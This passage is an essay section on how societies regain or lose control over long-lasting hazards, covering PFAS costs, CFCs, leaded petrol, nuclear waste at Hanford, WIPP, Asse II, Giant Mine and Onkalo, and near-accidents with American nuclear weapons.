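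More direct evidence of harm is mixed. Persson and colleagues cite a model of more than 12,000 chemicals in over 22,000 European water bodies, in which 15 compounds accounted for nearly 99.5% of the toxic pressure on wildlife. If that is right, regulators could remove most of the known pressure without assessing any of the backlog. However, the model can include only toxicity that researchers have measured or estimated, and it would have missed an effect like that of CFCs on ozone. Another study estimated that 0.17% of the ocean's surface was at risk from microplastics, rising to 1.62% by 2100. This is probably too low, because the usual sampling methods miss the smallest particles and much of the plastic sinks to the seabed.

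### The 2026 revisions

In 2023 the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson and colleagues expressed the 2022 argument as a numerical limit of zero, meaning that people should release no novel entities without full assessment. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities: Time for a Reboot* (2026), Jahnke, Bai and colleagues argue for replacing that limit. Six of the 14 people who wrote the 2022 paper also co-wrote this one.

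They argue that societies depend on many of these substances and couldn't fully assess them all. A limit of zero also doesn't help regulators decide which chemicals or regions to deal with first, and it is inconsistent with the other boundaries, which tolerate some risk. They instead propose "operational precaution", which accepts some uncertainty but aims to keep the combined stress from chemicals below a level that could weaken the Earth system.

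The paper proposes tracking production, accumulation and impact. For accumulation, it suggests measuring chemicals in wildlife and in remote places such as the polar regions, which a substance can usually reach only if it travels far and lasts a long time. For impact, researchers could expose living cells to extracts of water or soil, which tests the whole mixture, including unidentified chemicals. The paper would also move genetically modified organisms to the boundary for living nature, since they reproduce and spread genes, but would leave metals and radioactive elements where they are.

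This answers much of Kunnas's objection, because accumulation and impact do not depend on how many chemicals regulators have tested. But Jahnke and colleagues set no new numerical limits, and the cell tests still need validation, so nobody can yet say whether humanity is within the revised boundary.

*Towards safe and just planetary boundaries for novel entities* (Diamond, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of fairness. *Environmentally Safe and Just Pharmacy*, a paper on medicines in the environment, explains that safe boundaries keep the Earth system stable, while just ones also minimise harm to people and meet the needs of present and future generations. A worldwide total could look acceptable while people near a factory drank contaminated water. Diamond and colleagues propose a conceptual framework, meant to guide later work on limits, with three connected pillars that cover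 both well-known and poorly understood substances. They want societies to keep the benefits of novel entities while reducing the pressure on ecosystems and health.

Official assessments have not yet adopted these proposals. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities*, researchers still track the boundary by the share of chemicals in use that are untested. In September 2026 the Planetary Health Check, an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, put novel entities in its high-risk zone, according to Asianet Newsable's *7 Of Earth's 9 Safe Boundaries Are Now Breached*. With such a measure, a "high risk" rating reflects the lack of testing more than the damage.

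### Why PFAS don't break down

Cousins, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary*, called setting a single planetary boundary for all novel entities "an insurmountable task" and proposed a separate one for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). PFAS are a group of thousands of chemicals with fluorine atoms attached to carbon. They resist heat, water and grease, so manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and many industrial processes.

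PFAS are durable because the carbon-fluorine bond is the strongest single bond carbon forms in ordinary organic chemicals. In a fully fluorinated chain, the fluorine atoms also shield the carbon from chemical attack. Many PFAS partly break down, but only at their weaker bonds, and they usually leave a smaller PFAS that lasts. In the equation for stocks and flows, k is close to zero for PFAS, so almost everything people release adds to the stock.

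Biochemists knew about this stability early, so the persistence was foreseeable, but much of the harm was harder to predict. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026) describes experiments from the 1960s in which an enzyme removed the fluorine from a small molecule with one fluorine atom but left a similar molecule with three intact. In 1972 P. Goldman, the biochemist who reviewed this work, warned that the growing use of fluorocarbons was at least a potential threat to the environment, though he did not know what harm they would do. Cancer experts officially classed PFOA, one of the most common PFAS, as a human carcinogen only in 2024, about 75 years after it came onto the market.

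PFAS are now in water, wildlife and human blood around the world, including the Arctic. Cousins, Johansson and colleagues found that even rain on the Tibetan Plateau contained about 14 times as much PFOA, one of the PFAS, as the US health advisory for drinking water then allowed. But in 2024 the US government set a legal limit a thousand times higher than that advisory, partly because laboratories can't reliably measure concentrations much lower than that. The rain contained only about a seventieth of the legal limit, so whether the contamination counts as unsafe depends a good deal on which standard one uses.

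There has been some progress with individual PFAS. The American company 3M began phasing out its production of PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in 2000, and other companies later gave up PFOA. By 2017–2018 the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 85% and that of PFOA by more than 70%. People slowly excrete these chemicals, so blood levels can fall even though the chemicals remain in the environment. Manufacturers partly replaced them with other PFAS, which blood tests for the old ones don't detect.

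Scheringer and colleagues give four explanations for the slow response to PFAS. Authorities relied for years on voluntary action by industry. They assessed PFAS one by one, so a company could replace a restricted chemical with a close relative. They waited for evidence of significant risk, which appeared only after long and extensive use. By then, too many products depended on PFAS. Collingridge described this dilemma, but some of the dependence is avoidable. Chrome platers, for example, used PFOS to suppress toxic mist from their baths but can use suction instead.

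### What removal costs, and who pays

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency estimated in 2023 that PFAS sell for $50 to $1,000 a pound, while removing a pound from municipal wastewater and destroying it costs between $2.7 million and $18 million. By these figures, removal and destruction cost at least 2,700 times the purchase price.

Dilution explains most of the difference. The EU limit for a group of 20 PFAS in drinking water is 100 nanograms a litre. At that concentration, one kilogram is spread through 10 million cubic metres of water. Even at 10 cents per cubic metre, filtering it out would cost a million euros. Capturing it from the factory's waste, where it is far more concentrated, would be much cheaper.

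The newest European estimates, from a study that the European Commission released in January 2026, put the cost of PFAS pollution, including damage to health, at about €440 billion by 2050 if pollution continues at its current level. According to Water Online (2026), tackling releases at the source by 2040 would save €110 billion, while treating polluted water alone would cost more than €1 trillion. Tackling releases at the source would still leave €330 billion in costs, which suggests how much the existing stock of PFAS and the releases up to 2040 will cost.

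These totals depend on how thoroughly people decide to clean up. EWA's *The cost of PFAS pollution for our society* (2026) gives €330 billion to €1.7 trillion across its scenarios. The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050* reports that the health cost estimates cover only a few regulated PFAS out of thousands, so they are probably too low.

Water companies are the first to pay much of the cost, though they didn't make the chemicals. EurEau's *New Commission study highlights staggering societal costs of PFAS* (2026) puts the cost of meeting EU drinking-water rules at €3.8 billion in 2024. Removing the smallest PFAS as well would add €14–15 billion a year. EurEau represents water services and so has an interest in making others pay, but it takes these figures from the Commission's study. Unless governments or courts recover the money from the producers, households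 pay through their water bills or taxes.

Lawsuits have recovered some of the cleanup costs. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American public water suppliers between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion over 13 years, without admitting liability. Recovering costs is harder when the polluter has gone out of business. The chemical company Miteni contaminated the water of hundreds of thousands of people in northern Italy and went bankrupt in 2018. A court in Vicenza convicted 11 executives in 2025, but their prison sentences don't cover the cost of filtering the water.

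As of January 2026, the EU was preparing to propose a PFAS ban with exemptions, according to *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026).

### How governments regained control of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, 15 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, one of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, peaked in the early 1990s and had fallen by nearly a fifth by the early 2020s. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air, so if all releases had stopped at the peak, the concentration would have fallen by about 40% over the same period. The actual decline was slower because the treaty let developing countries continue production until 2010, and because old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak.

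The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, had several advantages. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. Members could tighten the limits as evidence came in. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. There are thousands of PFAS, with far more uses than CFCs, so a similar treaty for them would be harder to write and enforce.

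Scientists also kept checking whether countries were complying. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, probably because someone was making it illegally. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

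A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 Planetary Health Check still places ozone within its boundary, but Asianet Newsable reports that the recovery has slowed.

The choice of substitutes has gone less well. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed to cut them too. Scheringer and colleagues explain that some of the newest replacements break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, a PFAS that falls with the rain and accumulates. German authorities have proposed classifying it as toxic to reproduction. This may be a minor problem compared with the damage to the ozone layer, but it would be very hard to reverse.

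### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant in 1924, and public-health researchers warned the next year that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. American regulators allowed sales to continue, and most cars ran on leaded petrol for the next half century.

In the United States the decline began in the mid-1970s, partly because car makers were fitting catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol, and refiners had other ways to prevent knocking. In 1982 officials considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but surveys showed that Americans' blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the use of lead in petrol, and the government tightened the limits instead.

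The average blood lead level in children aged one to five fell by about 95%, from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–2016. Manufacturers had also removed lead from food cans and house paint, so its removal from petrol doesn't explain the whole decline. Blood lead levels fell much faster than CFC levels because the body clears most lead from the blood within months, although some stays in bone for decades.

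Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, but lead never breaks down. Researchers who sampled London's air between 2014 and 2018 found that up to 40% of the lead in its dust still came from leaded petrol, which Britain had banned at the end of 1999.

The phase-out of leaded petrol also shifted bromine into other products. Leaded petrol contained a bromine compound that kept lead from building up in engines, and Persson and colleagues report that this use accounted for 77% of the bromine used in the United States in the 1960s. As this demand fell, producers sold more bromine for flame retardants in furniture and electronics. Governments have since banned several of these flame retardants under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, because they last for years and build up in animals and people.

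## Waste that must be managed for generations: audits and accident investigations

PFAS and lead are hard to control partly because they have spread so widely. Most of the waste from making nuclear weapons, by contrast, is in known places behind fences, and governments have agencies to manage it. If people can control any long-lasting waste, they should be able to control this. It is also unusually well documented, because auditors and accident investigators can demand records and interview staff.

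The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, and in 1989 the Department of Energy created an Office of Environmental Management to clean up afterwards. The office has existed for 37 years, nearly as long as the 44 years in which its largest site, Hanford, made plutonium. It had a budget of about $8.5 billion in 2025 and estimates that the work could last until 2122, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), an audit of its costs by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has rated the department's contract management as high risk since 1990.

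### Hanford's tanks

At Hanford, in Washington State, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. This left about 525 million gallons of waste. They released some of it straight into the ground, buried some in drums, and put much of the most radioactive liquid in underground steel tanks, which the first engineers intended as temporary storage.

According to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, a report from May 2026, 177 tanks at the Hanford site hold about 55 million gallons (208 million litres) of radioactive waste. The Department of Energy estimated in 2025 that cleaning up the whole site would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work until 2086. The difference is about 26 times the annual nationwide budget of the department's clean-up office.

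The waste has settled into layers, with liquid full of dissolved salts on top, damp, sandy crystals below it, and a sludge like peanut butter at the bottom. Crews have to add liquid to get the waste out, which increases its volume. The next 22 tanks the department plans to empty hold between 4.7 million and 11.1 million gallons, depending on which ones it picks. It expects emptying them to leave about 24 million gallons to treat.

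Most of the older tanks have a single steel wall and have long outlived the roughly 20 years their designers expected. Crews have reduced the danger by pumping most of the free liquid out of the single-walled tanks into newer double-walled ones, which they had done by about 2004, and by removing the waste from 22 tanks as of February 2026. In the part of the site where those 22 tanks are, the department assumes that 12 of 43 single-walled tanks are leaking.

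### Glass or grout

The department's agreements with its regulators long required it to turn all the tank waste into glass. The department first separates the waste into a small, highly radioactive part and a much larger part, called low-activity waste, from which it removes 99% of the caesium and strontium. To make glass, a plant mixes the waste with minerals, melts the mixture at more than 1,100°C and pours it into steel containers. Glass dissolves very slowly, so it retains radioactive atoms even if water reaches it.

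The alternative for low-activity waste is grout, which workers make by mixing the liquid waste with cement-like powders and letting it set. Grout needs no furnace and costs much less than glass, but it is more porous, and some radioactive substances can seep out of it more easily.

The choice between glass and grout involves more than safety and expense, because making glass also creates new waste. The heat drives steam and some radioactive substances out of the melter, and the equipment that catches them produces this secondary waste. The department estimates that turning one gallon into glass creates 1 to 3 gallons of secondary waste, and an industry expert told GAO that the figure could be much higher. At the department's rate, putting 24 million gallons through the melter would create 24 million to 72 million gallons. Even with glass, the department plans to turn some of its secondary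 waste into grout.

The glass plant for low-activity waste finally began operating in 2025. It can treat only about 60% of that waste, and the department has not decided what to do with the rest. But in January 2025, after negotiations that began in 2020, the department, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State agreed that the department could turn the low-activity waste from those 22 tanks into grout. The department has until 2040 to empty the tanks.

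Grouting the 24 million gallons would cost between $480 million and $1.1 billion, not including transport or disposal. Some of the waste contains organic chemicals that can stop grout from setting, and destroying them could nearly triple the cost of grouting that portion. The department has tested the whole process on about 2,000 gallons, which trucks carried to Utah and Texas in 2025.

The agreement forbids the department to bury any of this grout at Hanford. The department is considering only two disposal sites, one 690 miles away in Utah and the other 1,600 miles away in Texas. Some tribes and officials in Oregon object to trucks or trains carrying radioactive liquid through their land. In 2022 the department's hazardous shipments covered more than 7.5 million miles without a recordable accident, which is reassuring. But part of the saving depends on other places being willing to take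 the waste.

### What the law calls the waste

The choice between glass and grout depends heavily on a legal definition. A second report with the same main title, GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), examines how the department classifies waste. A 1982 law counts the highly radioactive material left over from reprocessing used fuel as "high-level" waste, but it doesn't specify how radioactive "highly" is. The department therefore treats everything in Hanford's tanks as high-level until it formally decides otherwise, and hazardous-waste rules generally require this kind of high-level waste to be turned into glass.

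In 2001 a team reviewing the clean-up for the department complained that "there is no concentration below which HLW [high-level waste] ceases to be HLW". It found that some of this waste was less hazardous than low-level waste that the department was already allowed to bury near the surface. In 2024 GAO found that all the waste in 21 of Hanford's tanks might be below certain limits for low-level waste before any treatment.

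The results differ from state to state. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, crews empty a tank as far as is practical, fill it with grout and close it as low-level waste. They can do so partly because of a law Congress passed in 2004 after GAO asked for clarification. The law covers South Carolina and Idaho but not Washington State, and nobody has made a final decision about what will happen to Hanford's tanks once they are empty. The department adopted its own interpretation of the definition in 2019. It later agreed not to rely on that interpretation for waste it disposes of in Washington State, and Congress barred the department from spending its 2026 funds on applying the interpretation to any of Hanford's waste.

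The Department of Energy estimated in 2020 that reclassifying part of Hanford's tank waste could save between $73 billion and $210 billion. GAO has asked Congress three times since 2017 to clarify the department's authority at Hanford, and by December 2025 Congress had not done so.

Caution is warranted because the department that wants to relabel the waste would save money by doing so, and it and its predecessors let radioactive liquid into the ground. In the early 2000s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others sued over an earlier reclassification rule. They won in a lower court, but an appeals court threw out the case on procedural grounds without deciding who was right. A definition based on where waste came from is crude but hard for an agency to manipulate. A numerical limit on radioactivity would address both the crudeness and the risk of manipulation,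 provided that someone other than the department set it and checked the measurements.

The department has at least two workable responses for much of the waste at Hanford, although Ashby's theory would lead us to look for a lack of them. It lacks the authority to choose between them. Congress controls the definition and the budget, Washington State controls permits, and the department runs the site. The 2025 agreement shows that they can settle their differences, though it took more than four years and covers only some of the tanks.

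### Costs that the department could not explain

In March 2026 GAO reported that the estimated cost of the Department of Energy's most expensive continuing clean-up work had risen by about $75 billion since its last review in 2022. Hanford's tank waste accounted for $68 billion of this. GAO also said the department couldn't fully analyse why costs had risen and schedules had slipped.

Headquarters and the sites gave the auditors different current estimates for six of 13 large activities, and headquarters didn't always know why. The database that headquarters staff would check lacked recent reviews or independent cost estimates for nine construction and demolition projects. The department was also changing databases and had to ask a contractor to retrieve older figures. Nine of the 11 sites the auditors spoke to had lost key staff since January 2025, and the Nevada site had lost about 30%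 of its workforce.

A separate audit by the accounting firm KPMG found that $66.1 billion of the department's estimated clean-up liability, roughly an eighth of the total, was inaccurate or inadequately supported.

The department's officials replied that they had already known about the increases and had included them in other estimates given to Congress. If so, the $75 billion partly reflects old costs that were entered in a database late. Officials also expect the estimate for Hanford's tanks to fall once it accounts for a recent settlement. Both points make the increase less alarming, but managers still have poor feedback if they can't tell a real increase from a late entry.

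By June 2026, in response to the audit, the department had added missing project reviews to its database and required staff to upload future ones. It was still working on the second recommendation, to reconcile headquarters' cost figures with those from the sites.

GAO also found that the department had finished six of the large projects in the 2022 review, five of them early and under budget. The sixth, the demolition of Hanford's plutonium finishing plant, cost $204 million instead of $73 million. Even so, the six together cost $1,064 million against initial estimates of $1,121 million. They were mostly demolition jobs and disposal units similar to ones that crews had built before. Problems were concentrated in first-of-a-kind work, above all Hanford's main waste treatment plant, whose estimated cost rose by $1.7 billion over the same period. That estimate excludes the construction of a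 plant for the most radioactive waste, which could cost another $14 billion.

### Drum 68660

Workers have to know what is in a package of waste even after they have packed it. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), which opened in 1999, is a repository about 650 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. It takes waste containing plutonium and similar elements from weapons work. At 11.14 pm on 14 February 2014, an underground air monitor there detected a release of radioactivity.

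The trouble had started at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also in New Mexico, which had drums of nitrate salts left over from processing plutonium. Nitrates help other things burn, so the salts needed an absorbent that would not act as fuel. Specialists had recommended a mineral one, but in 2012 the laboratory's packing procedure specified an organic one, probably because someone had misheard or mistyped "inorganic", and workers therefore bought cat litter made from wheat.

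Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory packed drum 68660 on 4 December 2013. The laboratory was rushing to keep a promise to New Mexico to remove thousands of waste drums from above-ground storage by June 2014, made after a wildfire had come close to them. The drum reached the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground repository, in late January. The nitrate salts and organic cat litter inside were slowly reacting and heating up, and the drum burst 72 days after it was packed.

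Several people and organisations could have prevented this. Department of Energy's *Phase II Accident Investigation Board Briefing* (2015), which presents the official inquiry's findings, lists many failures, including these:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Hazard review at Los Alamos | Reviewers did not notice that the new absorbent was dangerous with nitrate salts |
| Records of the drums' contents | The records did not describe the contents accurately enough |
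| Programme that described the waste for WIPP | Staff approved revised descriptions without working out what the changes meant |
| Audits to certify the waste | Auditors left out key parts of how workers packed and described it |
| The department's office at Los Alamos | Officials did not oversee the contractor's procedures adequately |
| The department's headquarters | Managers did not supervise waste management effectively |

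WIPP itself had one more safeguard. The Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release* (2015) explains that the alarm made the ventilation system switch to filters, but some air leaked past them and out of an exhaust duct. Investigators blamed the leak on the design and condition of the ventilation system, and found that a weakened safety culture had delayed the response. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people. The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) adds that monitors detected traces of plutonium and americium outside the site.

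The board concluded that the accident was preventable. It found that the "local root cause" was the failure of the contractor running Los Alamos to understand and carry out the rules in its waste permit and the instructions from the department's Carlsbad office. The "systemic root cause" was that the department's Los Alamos office and its national programme for this kind of waste had failed to ensure that the laboratory's procedures were adequate. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Accident Investigation Board Concludes* reports that Ted Wyka, who led the inquiry, told the local press that the failure to follow guidelines mattered more than the litter.

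A separate technical team was more cautious and said it couldn't determine the cause of the breach with absolute certainty, according to an article republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. But the board's investigators used the pattern of burns and scorched plastic in the underground room to trace the start to drum 68660 and rule out other places.

One wrong instruction got through a series of checks, which added little protection because most of them relied on the same paperwork. Someone who opened the drum, or asked a chemist about wheat and nitrates, would have had a real chance of preventing the accident. This was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The reaction took more than two months, and nobody had to interpret confusing readings in a few minutes.

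WIPP was still shut more than a year later (Kramer, 2015, *Report faults management at Los Alamos and DOE for nuclear waste accident*). It began taking waste underground again in January 2017. Other drums contained the same mixture, so crews closed off the underground areas that held some of them, and Los Alamos kept the drums still on its site cool until workers could treat them. WIPP's new ventilation system was ready in March 2025, more than two years late, and cost $485 million. The department regained control of the repository, but this cost far more than using the right cat litter would have.

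### A salt mine that keeps moving

At WIPP a drum failed in a sound repository, whereas at Asse II, an old salt mine in Lower Saxony, Germany, the drums might have lasted for decades but the mine is unstable. Between 1967 and 1978 its operators put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste there. In some chambers they tipped the drums in with wheel loaders, according to *Ärger um die Atommüllfässer in der Asse*, an article in the German newspaper taz. Asse was officially a research mine, but it had in effect become a repository by 1971, as Business Panorama's *Atommüllbergung aus Asse* notes.

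Wiener Zeitung's *Im verstrahlten Verlies* describes a 1974 film in which the mine's operator claimed that salt mines could hold every kind of radioactive waste forever without danger. But two neighbouring mines, Asse I and Asse III, had already flooded. Of the 255 salt mines in northern Germany, 89 have filled with water. This is therefore a poor example of an unforeseeable effect, since people could have learned of the main danger from the neighbouring mines.

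Salt water has been coming into the mine since 1988. BGE's *On the trail of salt water* (2026) explains how the federal company that now runs the mine has dealt with it. From 1996 miners caught most of the water at a depth of 658 metres, above the main waste chambers, and pumped it out. Recently they caught about 12 cubic metres a day, roughly 80 bathtubs. In 2024 the collection point dried up because the water was taking another route down, and more of it began to arrive at 725 metres. Miners drilled boreholes to catch it, but its route changed again. In February 2026 they reached a crack near the old collection point, heard rushing water and saw it running down the wall.

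Such a small flow would be easy to handle if it stayed in one place, but the operators don't know where it will go next or whether it will suddenly increase. They can intercept it above most of the waste for now, though BGE does not consider the situation stable enough for retrieving the drums.

Since 2013, German law has required the drums to be retrieved without delay, unless retrieving them would endanger workers or residents too much. In 2020 BGE planned to start in 2033, but in April 2026 it gave up that date without setting a new one. According to BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026), the existing shafts can't be used, and difficult geology and delays in buying land have held up a new one. BGE expects to start clearing the building site in 2031 and to have the shaft's hoist ready in 2039. Miners can't start digging the tunnels to the waste until then. On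 that schedule, the hoist will be ready 61 years after workers finished putting the drums in, which took about 11 years.

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Asse-Räumung verschoben* reports that BGE has admitted its 2020 plan lacked detailed planning in many places. In 2020, the company estimated that preparations would cost more than €3 billion, and it now estimates about €4.7 billion. It says nobody can yet predict the cost of the retrieval itself. According to taz, no one has ever emptied an underground nuclear waste site.

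Christian Meyer, Lower Saxony's environment minister, accused BGE of postponing the retrieval indefinitely while preparing to flood the mine. His suspicion has some basis, since a previous operator wanted to close Asse by flooding it. But any responsible operator of a leaking mine would prepare for a flood, whatever it planned to do with the drums, so we can't infer BGE's intentions from the preparations. BGE has applied for a first licence and is still exploring the chambers. In August 2025 it looked into one of them through a hole the size of a tennis ball. The drums it could see seemed to be in good condition, according to BGE's *After around 50 years* (2025), but that chamber alone holds 7,464 packages.

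Of the cases in this section, Asse comes closest to lost control. People are monitoring the water that enters the mine and can still pump it out, but the plan to retrieve the waste requires the mine to stay stable for at least 13 more years, and conditions there changed unexpectedly in 2024. If water starts flowing in faster than the pumps can remove it before then, retrieval may become impossible.

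### Arsenic under Yellowknife

Radioactive waste becomes less radioactive over time. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which give off most of the radiation in Hanford's tanks, have half-lives of about 30 years, so only about a thousandth of them will remain after 300 years. Plutonium lasts far longer. Arsenic, by contrast, never decays, and Canada has 237,000 tonnes of arsenic trioxide dust in old chambers at Giant Mine, on the edge of the northern city of Yellowknife.

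The arsenic dust stored underground at Giant Mine is there because people tried to control air pollution. The mine produced gold from 1948, and roasting its arsenic-bearing ore released several tonnes of arsenic a day from the chimney in the early years. In 1951 a young Dene child died of arsenic poisoning, probably after swallowing contaminated snow. That year the company began catching the dust and blowing it into underground chambers. It expected permafrost to seal the chambers, but mining and warm air had thawed much of the surrounding ground.

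Arsenic trioxide dissolves in water, so if the mine flooded, the poison could reach Great Slave Lake. When the mine's owner went bankrupt in 1999, the federal government took over responsibility. It plans to freeze the chambers and the rock around them with thermosyphons, sealed tubes containing carbon dioxide. In winter, the liquid at the bottom of each tube absorbs heat from the ground and evaporates. The gas rises, condenses at the top, where the air is cold, and runs back down as liquid. The tubes need no electricity, and a trial that began in 2011 showed that they can freeze the ground. Workers must also keep pumping and cleaning the mine's water.

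The government at first proposed to do this forever. In 2013 the regional environmental review board limited the project to 100 years. It also required an independent review every 20 years and an oversight body that would pay for research into a permanent solution. There is still no agreed way to get rid of the arsenic. In 2022 the government put the cost of the project at C$4.38 billion, up from about C$1 billion in earlier estimates.

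The large block of frozen rock at Giant Mine would thaw slowly, so a broken tube or a neglected repair would not cause a disaster within days. Keeping it frozen depends more on whether governments are still paying for the work in the 2080s, after everyone who worked at the mine has died.

### Finland's alternative

Finland has tried to avoid the need for that kind of care. Its Onkalo repository, more than 400 metres down in very old rock on the island of Olkiluoto, is for used fuel from the country's power stations. Workers will put the fuel in copper canisters with cast-iron inserts, surround each canister with clay that swells when wet, and fill the tunnels. After they seal the repository, around the 2120s, it is supposed to stay safe without pumps, guards or repairs. In Ashby's terms, it protects by buffering, like the tortoise's shell.

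The timetable has held up well by the standards of such projects. In 1983 the Finnish government decided that a site should be chosen by 2000 and that disposal should start around 2020. The local council, which could have refused, accepted the repository in January 2000, and parliament approved it the next year. Digging began in 2004. Posiva, the company the power producers set up to handle disposal, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run without real fuel in 2024. At the end of 2025 the safety authority was still reviewing the application, which put disposal at least five years behind the schedule set four decades earlier.

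Germany is still looking for somewhere to put its most radioactive waste. In October 2026 BGE narrowed its search to less than 5% of the country, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Endlagersuche für Atommüll* (2026).

Several things made the work easier in Finland. The waste is solid fuel from five reactors with good records, whereas Hanford's tanks hold a mixture from several processes. The companies that produce the waste have paid into a state fund for its disposal since the 1980s, so the money doesn't depend on each year's budget. The local veto also meant that planners had to persuade nearby residents.

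Onkalo shows that a country can plan, pay for and build a repository roughly on schedule, but it is too early to call the design a success. Swedish researchers argued in 2007 that copper might corrode faster than expected in water without oxygen, and in 2018 a Swedish court wanted more evidence about a planned repository of the same type. The Swedish government approved that repository in 2022 after further study. Most specialists in the field think any such corrosion would be too slow to matter, but nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years.

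### Which sites get studied

Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong. Accident boards meet only after accidents, and GAO chose its sample of American projects by cost, which favours projects whose costs have grown. Newspapers far from Lower Saxony would have had no reason to write about the salt mine there if it had stayed dry.

The clean-up office began with 107 sites and considers its work finished at 92 of them. GAO's audit covers the other 15. Many of the finished sites were small and easy to clean up, but Rocky Flats, near Denver, was large and difficult. It made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons and had had serious fires. In the mid-1990s the department thought the clean-up would take about 65 years and cost about $37 billion. Contractors finished in 2005 for about $7 billion, under a contract that paid them more if they finished early and under budget.

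Rocky Flats is evidence against Winner's idea that large organisations always find reasons to carry on, since the people running this one earned more by closing it. Although the cleanup is described as finished, crews sent much of the waste to other places, including WIPP, and left some contamination in the ground. The government still monitors the middle of the site and keeps the public out of it. Some critics think it should have removed more of the contamination.

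Looking only at finished sites would also introduce a bias, because a slow leak may go unnoticed for decades after the inspectors leave. Asse, for example, would have counted as a success in 1974.

By the definition of control used so far, Hanford, WIPP and Giant Mine are mostly cases of late and expensive control. At each site, people know roughly where the waste is and can slow its spread and sometimes remove it, but they are doing this decades after it would have been cheap. The owners of Giant Mine could have dealt with the dust while they were still making money from the gold, and the department could have emptied Hanford's tanks while they were still sound. Savannah River shows that better choices are possible even late on. The department saved about $5 billion there by starting to give priority to removing radioactivity from the tanks instead of counting gallons.

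## Weapons stockpiles: what archives, audits and inspections record

Most of Hanford's plutonium went into nuclear weapons. A government that keeps such weapons has to prevent accidents, decide how many it needs, replace parts as they age and dismantle the weapons it no longer wants. It may do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, it may put good locks on its warheads without having chosen a sensible number of them.

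### Searching the archives for near-accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability research in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He considered these weapons a hard test for Perrow's theory because their record seemed to support the reliability researchers. None had caused a nuclear explosion by accident, and no false alarm had led to a launch. The nuclear forces also had most of what those researchers thought important, including leaders who took safety seriously, large budgets, plenty of backups and constant training.

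A record without disasters can't show whether Perrow's theory is right, because he also expected disasters to be rare. Sagan therefore looked for near-accidents in formerly classified documents and interviewed people who were present. He concentrated on times when the theory predicted trouble, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when forces on high alert had less slack than usual.

On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because someone was running a test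 tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

This method is good for finding out what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Sagan had no count of the nights when every alarm worked. He may also have missed incidents, since officers had reason to leave embarrassing ones out of the files.

### A safeguard that carried hydrogen bombs

In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, kept a B-52 circling near Thule in Greenland. The radar at Thule was supposed to give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed or had only lost its radio link.

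On 21 January 1968, foam cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire on an aircraft carrying four hydrogen bombs. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from an air base, and six of the seven crew members survived. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan pointed out that the aircraft, a backup for the warning system, could also have caused a false warning. If it had hit the base and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the aircraft's radio would have gone silent, and the sensors that detected nuclear explosions would have reported one. All three signals would have pointed to an attack on Thule, when the actual cause was a fire in some cushions. Engineers had designed the bombs to make an accidental nuclear explosion extremely unlikely, but adding the aircraft as a safeguard had still created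 a new way for a war to start by mistake.

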